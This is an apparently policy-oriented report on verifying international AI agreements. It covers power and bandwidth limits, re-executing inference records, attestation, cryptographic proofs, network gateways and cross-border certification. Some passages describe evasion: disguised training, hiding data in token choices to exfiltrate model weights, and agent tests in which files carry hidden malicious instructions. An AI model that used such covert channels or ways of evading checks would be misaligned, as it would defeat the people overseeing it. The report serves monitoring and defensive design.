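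An alarm from this detector means only that the work differs from the declaration. A scientific simulation would set it off as readily as training would. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly at a nuclear plant, which leads inspectors to ask questions before they accuse anyone. Kimpson tested one small model on one chip, but the operator of a busy commercial site may run dozens of models and update them often, and ordinary changes there could cause many such alarms.

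| Method | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter for a whole site (simulated) | At least 96% of five-minute windows caught | 27% of windows, but 87% of runs within a day | A simulation that resembles real sites |
| Current probe with a trained classifier | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Physical access to the chips |
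| The chip's own readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% caught | Readings that the operator cannot falsify |
| Current probe compared with declared work | At least 99.9% of windows caught | At least 99.9%, with no disguise adapted to the detector | A complete and honest recording |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the methods because the windows last from five seconds to five minutes and the disguises differ in difficulty. The site-wide meter has the lowest figure against a disguise, but it is the only method that inspectors could apply to a whole building with a few instruments.

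### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

Inspectors could make training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips within a group could exchange data at full speed, but the groups could communicate with one another and the outside world only very slowly. A group of this size can run a large model by itself. It can also train models, but 128 H100s at 40% of peak speed would need more than six years to reach 10^25 operations.

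The limit works because text is tiny compared with a training update. A token takes up about two bytes. An update contains a gradient for every parameter in the model, also at two bytes each, and each group has to send one and receive one at every step. Scher and Thiergart worked out the traffic for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. One update is about 810 gigabytes, and a step takes 6.2 seconds:

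training traffic = 810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB per second

A group of 128 chips running the same model can read about 40,000 tokens a second:

inference traffic = 40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 KB per second

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) made a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and assumed newer and faster hardware. Each training update is 1,342 gigabytes, so at ten seconds per step the traffic is about 134 gigabytes per second each way. For inference, a group of 72 chips might now process 720,000 tokens a second, which comes to 1.4 megabytes a second. The ratio is then about 93,000, which is still very large but smaller than the first estimate because inference has become much faster.

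Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each. Training produced a steady 1 gigabyte per second or more between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. They then checked whether image and video generation would exceed their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, and video needed less because each clip took so long to generate.

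The limit causes some trouble for honest operators. Scher and Thiergart suggest 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, at which loading Llama 3.1 onto the chips would take 75 days. The network equipment would therefore need a switch that occasionally allowed fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to ensure that nobody used it for anything but loading models. They would also check the cables, install cameras and perhaps shield each group against hidden radio links. Inspectors would need physical access but no access to code, and Scher and Thiergart think the scheme is feasible within two years. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype is easier to install but also easier to cheat, because it relies on monitoring software on the operator's own servers.

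### How distributed training weakens the limit

Researchers have worked for years on training models across distant computers with slow connections, mostly so that people without a large data centre can take part. Their methods reduce traffic mainly by compressing what the computers send and having them exchange updates less often. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, one such method cut the traffic between the servers from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

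Scher and Thiergart assumed that each approach could give a 100-fold saving and that a developer could combine them for a 10,000-fold saving. The table applies that assumption to both estimates.

| | Llama 3.1, 128 chips | DeepSeek-R1, 72 newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training traffic, each way | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Training traffic after a 10,000-fold saving | 13 MB/s | 13 MB/s |
| Inference traffic | 85 KB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
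| Remaining ratio | about 150 | about 9 |

In the first case, a limit of 125 kilobytes per second allows inference and slows even the training that needs the least bandwidth by a factor of about 100. In the second, that limit would severely impair the inference service. Raising it to 1.4 megabytes per second would slow the training only about ninefold, which might still deter a company but would be a fairly thin margin against a state. Inspectors could regain some of that margin by compressing the text, and many services run well below the assumed speed, so they could work under a lower limit.

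The assumption about combined savings has become more plausible since 2024. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) found that two kinds of saving worked together with a modest loss of performance, although only in models of up to a billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. *Agora* (2026) splits a model's layers among distant machines and compresses the data passing between them about a hundredfold.

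These projects show that inspectors cannot ignore a site merely because its outside connection is slow by data centre standards. They do not show that anyone can train a leading model at 1 megabit per second, because ordinary internet connections are often hundreds of times faster. Scher and Thiergart also considered a model split by layers, as in *Agora*, and calculated that with hundredfold compression it could process about 1,250 tokens a second under their limit. Llama 3.1 trained about 2,000 times faster. The limit would have to be very strict, and the parties would have to revise it as both training and inference changed. Smaller models would also need tighter limits, since their updates are smaller.

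These methods may also affect detection by power meter. Kimpson and colleagues tested only conventional training, in which all the chips pause together about once a second, so their detection rates may not apply to training that rarely exchanges updates.

Scher and Thiergart raise a further difficulty that better instruments would not solve. Generating synthetic data could come to account for most of the computing in a training project. A site that generated this data would pass every test of whether it ran only inference, because that is all it would be doing. It could then send the text, which is small enough to fit within the bandwidth limit, to a much smaller site for training.

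## Checking which model is running and what it is used for

A site that runs only inference may still be running a forbidden model. Under the sample rule between two states, a covered model may answer queries only if it has passed a test of whether it assists with biological and chemical weapons. To check compliance, inspectors have to establish which model produced the site's outputs and that it passed the test. If the agreement also limited what people could do with the model, inspectors would have to establish that each use was permitted.

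These three claims are easy to confuse, because "the site runs an approved model" sounds as if it covers them all. But even a perfect record of which model ran doesn't show what that model can do, and a model that did well in its test can still help someone break into a bank. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, current methods already go some way towards proving which model is running. Companies have a commercial reason to want this proof, since it would show whether an insider had tampered with their model.

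### One job from start to finish

Suppose the operator of the site with 10,000 H100s calculates a fingerprint from its model's parameters and gives it to the inspectors before the site opens. The inspectors can't work out the parameters from the fingerprint, and the operator can't later find a different model with the same fingerprint.

When the query arrives, the model writes the summary and the operator stores a record of the prompt, the answer, the model's fingerprint and the settings. The operator then calculates a hash of the record, a short code that works like the fingerprint, and sends the hash to the inspectors. By the end of the day, the inspectors have a long list of hashes without having read any of the contracts.

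The inspectors now pick some hashes at random. The operator must deliver the matching records and the model to what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspectors supply, guard and operate the chips there, so they can trust the results. The operator's side controls the outer room, searches people as they leave and blocks every connection except a narrow one for the results. It may have to enclose the cluster in metal to stop radio signals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests something similar, a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.

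The cluster runs the prompt again and compares the two answers. The inspectors learn only whether the answers match. Because the operator hands over the hashes first, it can't rewrite a record after learning which ones the inspectors have picked.

### How many records to check

If a share *f* of the records is false and the inspectors check *n* of them at random, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

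| Share of false records | 300 checked | 3,200 checked | 32,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 96% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a larger site does not need a larger sample. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that re-running 3,200 records of 6,000 tokens each would take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed could do that in under three hours.

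Rare cheating is much harder to catch. The site declares 50 trillion tokens each month, or about 8.3 billion records at 6,000 tokens per record. Suppose the operator used a forbidden model for 1,000 of AISI's longest cyber attempts, at 50 million tokens each, and logged the work under the approved model's name. About 0.1% of the records would be false, and a monthly sample of 3,200 records would include at least one of them 96% of the time. If the operator made only ten attempts, the chance would fall to 3%.

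The inspectors could restore the 96% by checking 320,000 records, which would keep a server of eight H100s busy for about a day and a half. That amount of computing is manageable. The bigger drawback is that a hundred times as many customers' records would have to enter the trusted cluster.

All these figures assume that the comparison detects every false record and never flags an honest one. In practice, honest records often do not match exactly.

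### Why the same query can give different answers

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on its order. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

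An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many queries it is processing together. The order slightly changes the totals, which can change the model's choice when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. Every later token is then based on different preceding text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

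A dishonest operator could blame any mismatch on rounding. Inspectors can respond by deciding how much difference to tolerate or by reproducing the rounding.

### Setting a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues take the first approach. To choose a token, a model gives each candidate a score, the software adds some random noise to the scores, and the highest total wins. A number called a seed determines all the noise. If the inspectors know the seed, they can reproduce the noise exactly, which leaves only rounding to cause honest disagreements. They run the operator's text through their own copy of the model and calculate for each token:

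gap = total for the inspectors' preferred token − total for the operator's token

The gap is zero when the two agree, and they agreed on more than 98% of tokens. The inspectors cap the extreme values, average the gap over many tokens and compare the result with that from honest runs. Checking a finished text is typically three to five times as fast as writing one, because the chips can process all its tokens at once.

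The researchers tried this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They generated about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups per model, some honest and some altered. With false alarms held to 1%, the test needed at most 300 tokens, about one short answer, to detect almost perfectly when a model's parameters had been compressed to four bits. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler loss of precision in the model's working memory. A treaty partner would worry more about a completely different model, which should be easier to detect because its output would differ from the expected output more often.

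The test did worse when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips. For the largest model, it could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in randomness or a fault that affected 1% of tokens. It worked well again once the checking equipment matched the operator's, so a trusted cluster would ideally have the same chips as the site.

False alarms are a more serious problem. If inspectors judged each record separately at a 1% false-alarm rate, a sample of 3,200 would produce about 32 false alarms. If 0.1% of records were false, inspectors would have to pick out only about three real violations from among those alarms. They could pool the evidence from many records, but that works best against an operator that cheats all the time.

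They could also compare the model's internal values as it processes the text. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) stores 258 bytes of such data for every 32 tokens and reports no errors in tests on several types of chip. A version by Karvonen and colleagues detected four-bit compression from two tokens. However, these values show only that the declared model processed the text at some point. An operator could generate the text with a forbidden model, run the approved one over it afterwards, and submit genuine values. The seed test is harder to fool because the forbidden model would have to choose the same tokens as the approved one. The operator must not choose the seed alone, or it could try many until one suited it.

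Any tolerance also lets an operator hide messages in the output by using the choice between two almost equally acceptable tokens to encode information. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that seed checks can keep this hidden information below 0.5% of the possible maximum, or about 0.1 bits per token, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. At 0.1 bits per token, an operator who controlled every answer could still hide 625 gigabytes in the 50 trillion tokens the site produces each month, enough to smuggle out a secretly trained model the size of Llama 3.1 in about 39 days.

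### Reproducing the rounding exactly

Cankaya, who works at MIRI, found that most of these differences are not random at all. On several types of Nvidia chip with ordinary software, the same job gave results that were identical to the last bit as long as five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the model's exact parameters
- the way the operator had split the model among chips
- the software versions
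- the batch size, or number of queries processed together, at each step.

A100 GPUs in two companies' data centres produced identical results, except in a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. One of the tested models, Kimi-K2-Thinking, used these routines.

The first four items rarely change, and the batch size is a single number per step, so an operator can log them with almost no overhead. Earlier attempts to make inference reproducible forced the software to add numbers in a fixed order, which slowed it by about 20% in one case.

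Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. For one part of a model with 4 billion parameters, it matched every intermediate value on four types of Nvidia chip. In a test on 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million values for the more complicated attention part, which relates each token to earlier ones. Inspectors might therefore be able to check a site without owning any of its chips. The program is slow, but Cankaya's figures imply that a few dozen ordinary processors could handle 3,200 records a day.

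With exact matching, an honest record passes and any mismatch needs an explanation, so the sampling formula works as intended. The rounding can also expose hidden work, because adding an undeclared query to a batch changes the batch size, which often changes the rounding of the declared queries. But Cankaya found that this effect disappeared when the chips were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. It also disappears with software that stops batch size from affecting the rounding, which makes answers easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released such software with its V4 model.

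The imitation program covers only Nvidia chips, and Cankaya has not yet extended it to mixture-of-experts models, which use different parameters for different tokens and include most leading models. The extension looks feasible, because the mixture-of-experts models that Cankaya ran on real chips were reproducible, except for Kimi. Checking a site full of Huawei chips would require a new study or a trusted cluster with Huawei chips.

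### Logging what leaves the building

Re-execution tests only the records that an operator submits, so it cannot detect a job left out of the log. Compute accounting limits how much work an operator can omit, but with a large margin of error. Baker and colleagues add that even a reproducible record may be deceptive if the declared software contains code designed to fool the check. Inspectors would have to examine the code too, preferably with automated tools inside the trusted cluster.

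A network tap would give inspectors a log that the operator did not write. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a gateway for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes everything that passes through and sends the inspectors only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and must produce whatever the inspectors ask for. If a secret job's results left through one of these cables, the operator would have to account for them.

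The inspectors might use the gateway to spy, and the operator might rig it, so the design includes no processor that both must trust. Each side supplies some of the components and monitors the other side's components through optical splitters, which are simple pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre. The operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else reaches the inspectors.

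Ordinary network messages also contain fields for arbitrary numbers, where an operator could hide data. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly. Each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can control the result. The gateway also releases messages on a fixed schedule, which makes it hard to hide data in their timing.

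The gateway would still leave some ways to leak information. The operator of 200,000 chips could send out about a thousand bits a day by faking hardware failures at chosen times. The wording of the answers could carry far more, up to 40 million bits per second if inspectors tolerated 0.1 bits per token, so the gateway would work much better alongside exact re-execution. The gateway also cannot stop a secret job whose result is only a few words long.

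Inspectors would have to make sure that the site had no other connection, such as a hidden radio or signals sent through the power lines. Nobody has yet built and tested the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

Taps between servers inside the data centre would show more of the work. Baker and colleagues calculate that a connection carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the taps could store only samples. Researchers don't yet know how to reliably tell from such samples whether the chips did only the declared work.

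### Asking the chips

With attestation, inspectors rely on a signed statement from the hardware instead of a second run. Each chip has its own key and a certificate that leads back to a root key, which the chip maker keeps secret. When the machine starts, protected hardware calculates a hash of the software being loaded and signs the hash. The signed statement can also include a new random number from the inspectors, which prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. The inspectors trace the signatures back to the chip maker and compare the hash with those on a list of approved software.

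An AI server needs two such statements, because an ordinary processor controls the AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which an Intel processor produces the statement about the software and an Nvidia chip produces the one about itself. The hardware encrypts the data passing between them, and the AI chip releases its encryption keys only after the whole chain of checks has passed.

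A valid statement proves that particular software started on a genuine chip. To prove that a model gave a particular answer, the software also has to check the model's fingerprint and sign the answer. Baker and colleagues call the result a workload certificate. They suggest that the chips also keep a secure count of their certificates, so that the operator can't delete one unnoticed. Even then, the certificates don't cover what runs on other machines.

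Each state must trust the chip's design, the factory that made it and the people who guard the root key. With Intel and Nvidia hardware, China would have to trust two companies subject to American law. The United States would have the same difficulty with Huawei. Anyone who misused the root key could make a fake chip look genuine, so the two governments would also have to agree on who certifies the devices.

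The evidence suggests that hardware-based checks are less reliable when the operator under suspicion holds the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) discusses two attacks disclosed in 2025 that require physical access and exploit a weakness that only new hardware can fix. It notes that tightly guarded data centres are safer from such attacks. That helps a hospital that rents a machine from a cloud company, but under a treaty the guards may work for the government that wants to cheat. *PAL*M* (2026), a system that uses Intel and Nvidia hardware to attest to the properties of large models, explicitly excludes physical attacks from its scope.

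Baker and colleagues are also sceptical of the chips now in use. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind, both its own and AMD's. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The AViD report concludes that attestation alone is unlikely to be enough against a state that controls the data centre. Sealed enclosures and cameras under the inspectors' control would make it more useful. Attestation may already be good enough between allies, who mainly worry about dishonest companies.

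Current protected environments are also poorly suited to models that take up several terabytes of memory. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which the provider divides the model into blocks of layers and records hashes of the values that pass between blocks. The customer then recomputes only a few chosen blocks in a protected environment. A mismatch would show that the provider had substituted another model or invented the output.

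### Proving the calculation mathematically

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a verifier check a model's calculation without rerunning it or trusting the operator's hardware. The operator translates every step of the calculation into equations and commits to all the numbers in them. The verifier then checks the equations at randomly chosen points. An operator that had changed even one number would almost certainly fail, so a short check can cover billions of steps. A proof that reveals nothing except that the claim is true is called a zero-knowledge proof.

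These proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a single inference by a 7-billion-parameter model using zkLLM, a well-known system. By November 2026, Solberg had proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents (*Sable*, 2026). Across the models tested, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg compares Sable with Anthropic's FlashProve, which keeps the parameters secret and handles about 111 tokens per second on an H100. FlashProve works on a 400-billion-parameter model, although each token uses only about 16 billion of those parameters.

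At Sable's price, spot checks are already affordable, since proofs for 3,200 records of 6,000 tokens each would cost about $300. Proving all of the site's 50 trillion monthly tokens would cost about $780 million, so inspectors would still have to sample.

The operator would also have to change the model it offers. Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem but loses some accuracy. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this version and the original agreed on the most likely token 86% of the time. The whole-number versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

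Sable's proofs can also reveal secrets about a model, because they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's parameters. At 3,200 proofs a month, inspectors would pass that number in just over six months. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for open-weight models.

FlashProve avoids that leak but works on passages of 1,024 tokens and doesn't check the random choice of tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is meant to prove the answers of commercial services without changing how they run, while hiding their secret instructions and reasoning. So far this has taken 450 seconds of chip time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that the method keeps this information secret is unfinished.

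*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a compromise that requires less computation. The operator commits to all the intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it exposes the parameters along that path.

### Linking the model to its test

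All these methods can identify a model, but none shows by itself that the model is safe. If evaluators test a model's safety in the trusted cluster and sign the result together with the model's fingerprint, inspectors can later check that the site runs a model with the same fingerprint. If the operator trains the model further, the fingerprint changes and the old result no longer applies.

In a weapons test, the evaluators don't want to reveal their questions about making pathogens, and the developer doesn't want to reveal the model's parameters. The UN board describes a protected environment that could help keep both secret. The two sides would review the test software together, each would add its secret material, and both would see only the result. The board warns that this would probably not withstand every attack available to a state. Baker and colleagues suggest a backup test on separate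 chips with different questions, so that one flaw would be less likely to spoil both tests.

A model can pass a test with a small token budget and fail it with a larger one, so the signed result should state the budget, the tools and any standing instructions. Inspectors could compare these with the records they sample for re-execution, and would notice if the operator was giving the model far more freedom than the evaluators gave it.

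### Judging what people did with the model

Re-execution can establish that a prompt and its answer are genuine, but someone still has to decide whether the use was allowed. A program in the trusted cluster could read the sampled records and report only how many looked suspicious, but it would have to infer the customer's purpose from the text alone.

Sampling is also a poor way to find rare misuse. If one query among the month's 8.3 billion helped someone build a weapon, a sample of 3,200 would have about one chance in 2.6 million of including it. The inspectors would need half of all the records to have an even chance. They could more realistically check for a pattern, such as whether 1% of a supposedly civilian site's work was military. The UN board lists use in a particular industry, such as healthcare or finance, among the things states might verify.

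| Method | This model ran | This model passed its test | The use was permitted | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Yes, for the sampled records | Only with a signed result for the same fingerprint | Confirms the text, but someone must judge it | The trusted cluster receives the model and the sampled records; inspectors see the result |
| Network tap | Not alone, but it exposes altered or missing records | No | No | Inspectors see hashes and the volume of traffic |
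| Attestation | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes, if the test ran on sound hardware | Only as far as approved software can classify queries | Inspectors see which chips and software the site uses |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes, for the jobs proved | Can prove the model's answers in the test, but not that the test was a good one | No | Almost nothing with zero knowledge; otherwise parameters may leak |

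Re-execution intrudes most on customers' privacy, because the operator has to keep their prompts until the inspectors have drawn a sample. The prompts may include medical records or classified documents, and some customers now pay for services that retain nothing. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage costs roughly 0.01% as much as inference.

They suggest several ways to reduce the risk. Operators could encrypt the records, keep them in the customer's own country and delete them after a few days instead of the 180 in the sample rule. Large customers could store their own records and submit them on request. Inspectors could choose their sample from the hashes straight away, so the operator could delete everything else. Another option is to exempt customers with small amounts of data, after checking the identities of a few to confirm that they were small. Those customers would keep their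 privacy, but inspectors would have to take their word for what they had asked the model to do.

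## Recognising another country's checks

Testing a model and re-running its records cost money, and every extra government that wants to do both needs access to more secrets. If ten countries each required their own safety test and a developer updated its model every month, the developer would face 120 tests a year, compared with 12 under mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the others' results. Ansari points out that no country can set up mutual recognition alone.

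The saving from recognising another country's checks depends on trusting assessors whom the accepting regulator doesn't supervise, and establishing that trust takes work. The European Union and the United States accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but the American regulator first assessed the inspectorate of every EU member state and finished only in 2019.

### One certificate, from Singapore to Canada

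Suppose Singapore and Canada agreed to recognise each other's results on the weapons test in the sample rule, and a company in Singapore wanted to serve a model to Canadian customers.

Before one government could recognise another's checks, the two would need a common test, with the same questions, computing budget, tools and pass mark. National rules seldom give this much detail. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments tend to name the same mechanisms, such as audits or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), without stating thresholds. Two countries that both require red-teaming may therefore have no common result to recognise.

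They would also need an accredited assessor, one that a national accreditation body has found competent and independent. Canada wouldn't have to examine every assessor in Singapore if it trusted the body that accredits them. Other industries already work this way, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests extending two international accreditation networks, IAF and ILAC, to AI. There are few assessors to accredit so far. In the twenty jurisdictions, companies mostly check themselves, and Dubai's financial centre has the most explicit scheme for outside certification.

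The assessor in Singapore runs the test and issues a certificate listing the model's fingerprint, the version of the test, the token budget, the tools, any filters in use, and an expiry date. Canada may want to audit the file of evidence behind the certificate. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) recommends a fixed structure for such files, in which a test report or process record supports each claim and a log tracks later changes. An auditor can then follow the file without asking the company to explain it.

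The assessor signs the certificate with a cryptographic key. The regulator in Ottawa looks up that key on a list the two governments share, confirms that nobody has altered the certificate, and checks that it covers the service being offered. The regulator then accepts the result without a new test. The regulator still needs attestation or re-execution to show that the model with that fingerprint is the one answering Canadian queries.

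Three weeks later, the assessor discovers that the test questions had leaked and the model had been trained on them. Singapore withdraws the certificate, but the withdrawal has no effect in Canada until the Canadian regulator hears of it. If Canada updates its copy of the register once a day, the service could run for up to 24 hours on a withdrawn certificate. In that time, a cluster at the American rental threshold could generate about 160 billion tokens, on the earlier estimate. A stolen signing key would be worse, because the governments would have to cancel every certificate signed after the theft, and the thief could evade this by backdating signatures unless someone other than the assessor recorded the dates.

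The two regulators may also disagree. Canada might run a spot check that the model fails, and the assessor might reply that Canada used a larger token budget. A neutral body could repeat the test, but the agreement has to specify what happens to the service in the meantime. Letting a government suspend the service until the case ends would give it an easy way to block a foreign competitor, but forbidding suspension could leave a dangerous model in use for months. One compromise would allow a suspension of, say, 30 days, after which the government must produce evidence.

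Recognition also gives companies a reason to look for a lenient assessor. Suppose each of ten countries has an assessor with a 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If the developer can apply to all ten and their mistakes are independent, its chance of getting at least one certificate is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

A shared register of failed applications would remove much of this problem, provided that assessors reported failures as promptly as passes.

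Some allies have taken first steps towards recognising each other's checks. Under an October 2026 partnership, the United Kingdom and Canada will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of AI security practices, according to the text published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The Canadian and Korean safety institutes agreed in July to exchange evaluations and support common standards for them, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Neither text commits a regulator to accept a foreign certificate.

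### Laws that attach to different things

A certificate is useful abroad only if it can satisfy a requirement in the foreign law. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for providers of general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The United States has state laws, including California's SB 53, but no federal law that requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out.

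A foreign regulator would also have trouble finding its counterpart. Delo describes Chinese oversight as divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and others, with no central body for AI safety. Many of the best technical experts work in research institutes that can't compel a company to give them access. In the United States, California can regulate developers but can't sign a treaty. The main American testing centre can't license models, and its budget is $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute.

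The EU has the most developed process for certifying AI, though it mainly covers systems rather than models. According to *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a company that follows the official European standards benefits from a "presumption of conformity", and outside assessors called notified bodies examine some high-risk systems. Under Article 39 of the Act, the EU can let assessors from another country do this work if it has an agreement with that country. But general-purpose models have no equivalent certificate. Their providers carry out the evaluations and the Commission supervises, so it would treat the certificate from Singapore as evidence at most.

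*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that European standards bodies had missed their original 2025 target and were still drafting the standards. It also warns against relying on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company can hold that certificate and still sell a system that breaks the Act, because certification doesn't require testing the system.

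### Records that cannot leave the country

Privacy law is a different obstacle, since a foreign inspector who re-runs queries may see what customers wrote. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run, and that the law on such monitoring is underdeveloped.

Sending the records abroad may be illegal. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Under China's Data Security Law, companies need official approval to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies. An agreement on inference could provide the legal basis in both cases, but each government would have to write it into domestic law and defend it to people whose queries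 a rival state might read.

Recognition offers a way round this. An assessor in Frankfurt could re-run 3,200 records on German soil and send the other country only a signed statement that all of them matched. No customer's text would cross the border, which would also satisfy data-residency rules that keep certain records in the country. However, the assessor answers to the government under inspection. Canada might accept such a statement from Germany, but the United States and China would be very unlikely to accept one from each other. Rivals would therefore need their own people or equipment in the room, as in the trusted cluster.

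Data residency rules can also hide a customer's overall pattern of use. If a customer sends queries through sites in Germany, Japan and Brazil, and each site's logs have to stay in that country, no assessor sees them all. The three assessors could exchange daily token counts for each account, but they would first have to establish which accounts belonged to the same customer, and that may mean sharing personal data.

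### One rule and four kinds of filter

If the agreement required every service to refuse at least 95% of an agreed list of questions about weapons, an assessor would have to test something different at each of the four American vendors, because they filter so differently. Anthropic's score would roughly match what customers receive, but Google's would depend on the settings a customer had chosen. The assessor would have to pick one customer's design at Amazon, and decide at OpenAI whether to count a filter that an application's builder may never use.

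The same model, with the same fingerprint, could pass behind one filter and fail behind another. The assessor could test the weakest setting available to any customer. The certificate would then hold for every customer, but a service might fail even though nearly all its customers use stricter settings. Testing the default setting would be more lenient to vendors, but the certificate would stop applying as soon as a customer changed that setting. Testing the model without any filter would give the most comparable results but would ignore the protection vendors have added.

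The institutes that test models for governments have not settled this either. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the testing of whole systems, not just models, among the areas where they had not yet agreed on best practice.

Recognising checks on Chinese services is also politically difficult, because these services have to filter content that European law protects. China and the EU would therefore interpret a general certificate for "harmful output" differently. They could recognise each other's certificates much more easily if these covered only biological and chemical weapons.

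### What joint testing has shown

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the nearest thing to a group of mutually trusted assessors. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability.

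The members have published three joint exercises: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and one on agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in detail. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions. Human annotators judged whether the agent had behaved safely. One model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the other about 23%. Some pass rates had reached 99% in the previous exercise,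 which tested conversation, though with different models and tasks. A certificate based on conversational tests would be weak evidence of how safely the same model behaves as an agent.

The samples were too small for a pass mark. For a model that passes 46% of 156 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 8 percentage points

A model with that score could have a true score anywhere between 38% and 54%, so a regulator with a pass mark of 50% couldn't tell whether it had passed. Reducing the margin of error to two points would take about 2,400 tasks. The institutes also ran each task only once per model and language, and a second run might have produced different results.

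Automated scoring would make larger tests practical, but it did poorly here. Two other models judged the same behaviour. The better one disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the annotators, but they were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. If an agreement relied on such judges, the same conduct could get different results in different languages.

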